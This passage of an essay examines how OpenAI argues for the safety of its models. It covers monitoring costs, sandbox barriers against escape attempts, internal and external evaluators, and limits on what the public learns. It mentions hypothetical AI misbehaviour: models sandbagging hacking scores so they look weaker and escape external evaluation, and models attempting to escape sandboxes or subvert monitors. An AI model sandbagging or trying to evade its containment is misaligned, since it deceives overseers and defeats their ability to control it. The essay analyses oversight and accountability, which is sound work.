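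This is still a list of good practices rather than a safety case by the standard of Goemans and colleagues. A safety case would need an argument that the practices together are enough, and a description of the evidence that would show they aren't. OpenAI says it is working on a framework. By November it described safety cases as part of its process, with a safety review before a model moves to each new stage. thezvi, a commentator often critical of the company, wrote that full implementation might not be enough but would be far better than current practice.

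The practices are also expensive. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. A rival that skipped monitoring would save that money, so a voluntary standard is hard to sustain.

### When a developer concedes the ability

Recent documentation for the strongest models no longer argues that they are bad at hacking. According to OpenAI's *Safety Systems*, the company's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra covers the model's critical cybersecurity capabilities, stronger alignment and safeguards against misuse, and expanded monitoring. The overview thus acknowledges the dangerous ability and bases the argument for safety on alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Astra's system card likewise devotes much of its space to whether the model deceives or oversteps, including results from AISI and Apollo.

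A safety argument is less fragile if the developer assumes that the model can find and exploit new flaws. A sandbagged hacking score then gives the developer no reason to relax its safeguards, and the first three premises matter much less. The developer instead has to show that the barriers hold against a capable attacker, that monitors would detect an escape attempt, and that the model rarely makes one.

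### Who checks the claims

Much of the checking happens inside OpenAI. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. AISI and CAISI test models from outside, but under agreements that OpenAI entered voluntarily.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* requires developers to use independent external evaluators unless they can't find a qualified one or can show that their model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Similarity depends partly on comparable benchmark results. A model that sandbagged, or that the developer tested poorly, could look similar to a weaker and safer one, so the developer could skip external evaluation when it would be most useful.

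On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its work from within. thezvi sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months to examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, which studies how AI systems behave, will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of OpenAI's models.

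These assessments suit the argument that a model would not try to escape. None of them, as described, includes an independent attack on the sandbox, so the evidence that the boundary holds still comes mainly from OpenAI's own attackers.

The terms also limit what the public will learn. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects its report. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

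Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-like access. Three former OpenAI safety researchers see the November terms as a retreat from that promise, and thezvi agrees that the access falls well short. He thinks the assessments are a worthwhile first step, but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Until someone outside the companies checks whether they follow their own practices, accepting a claim such as "the sandbox in use is the one we tested" means trusting the developer.
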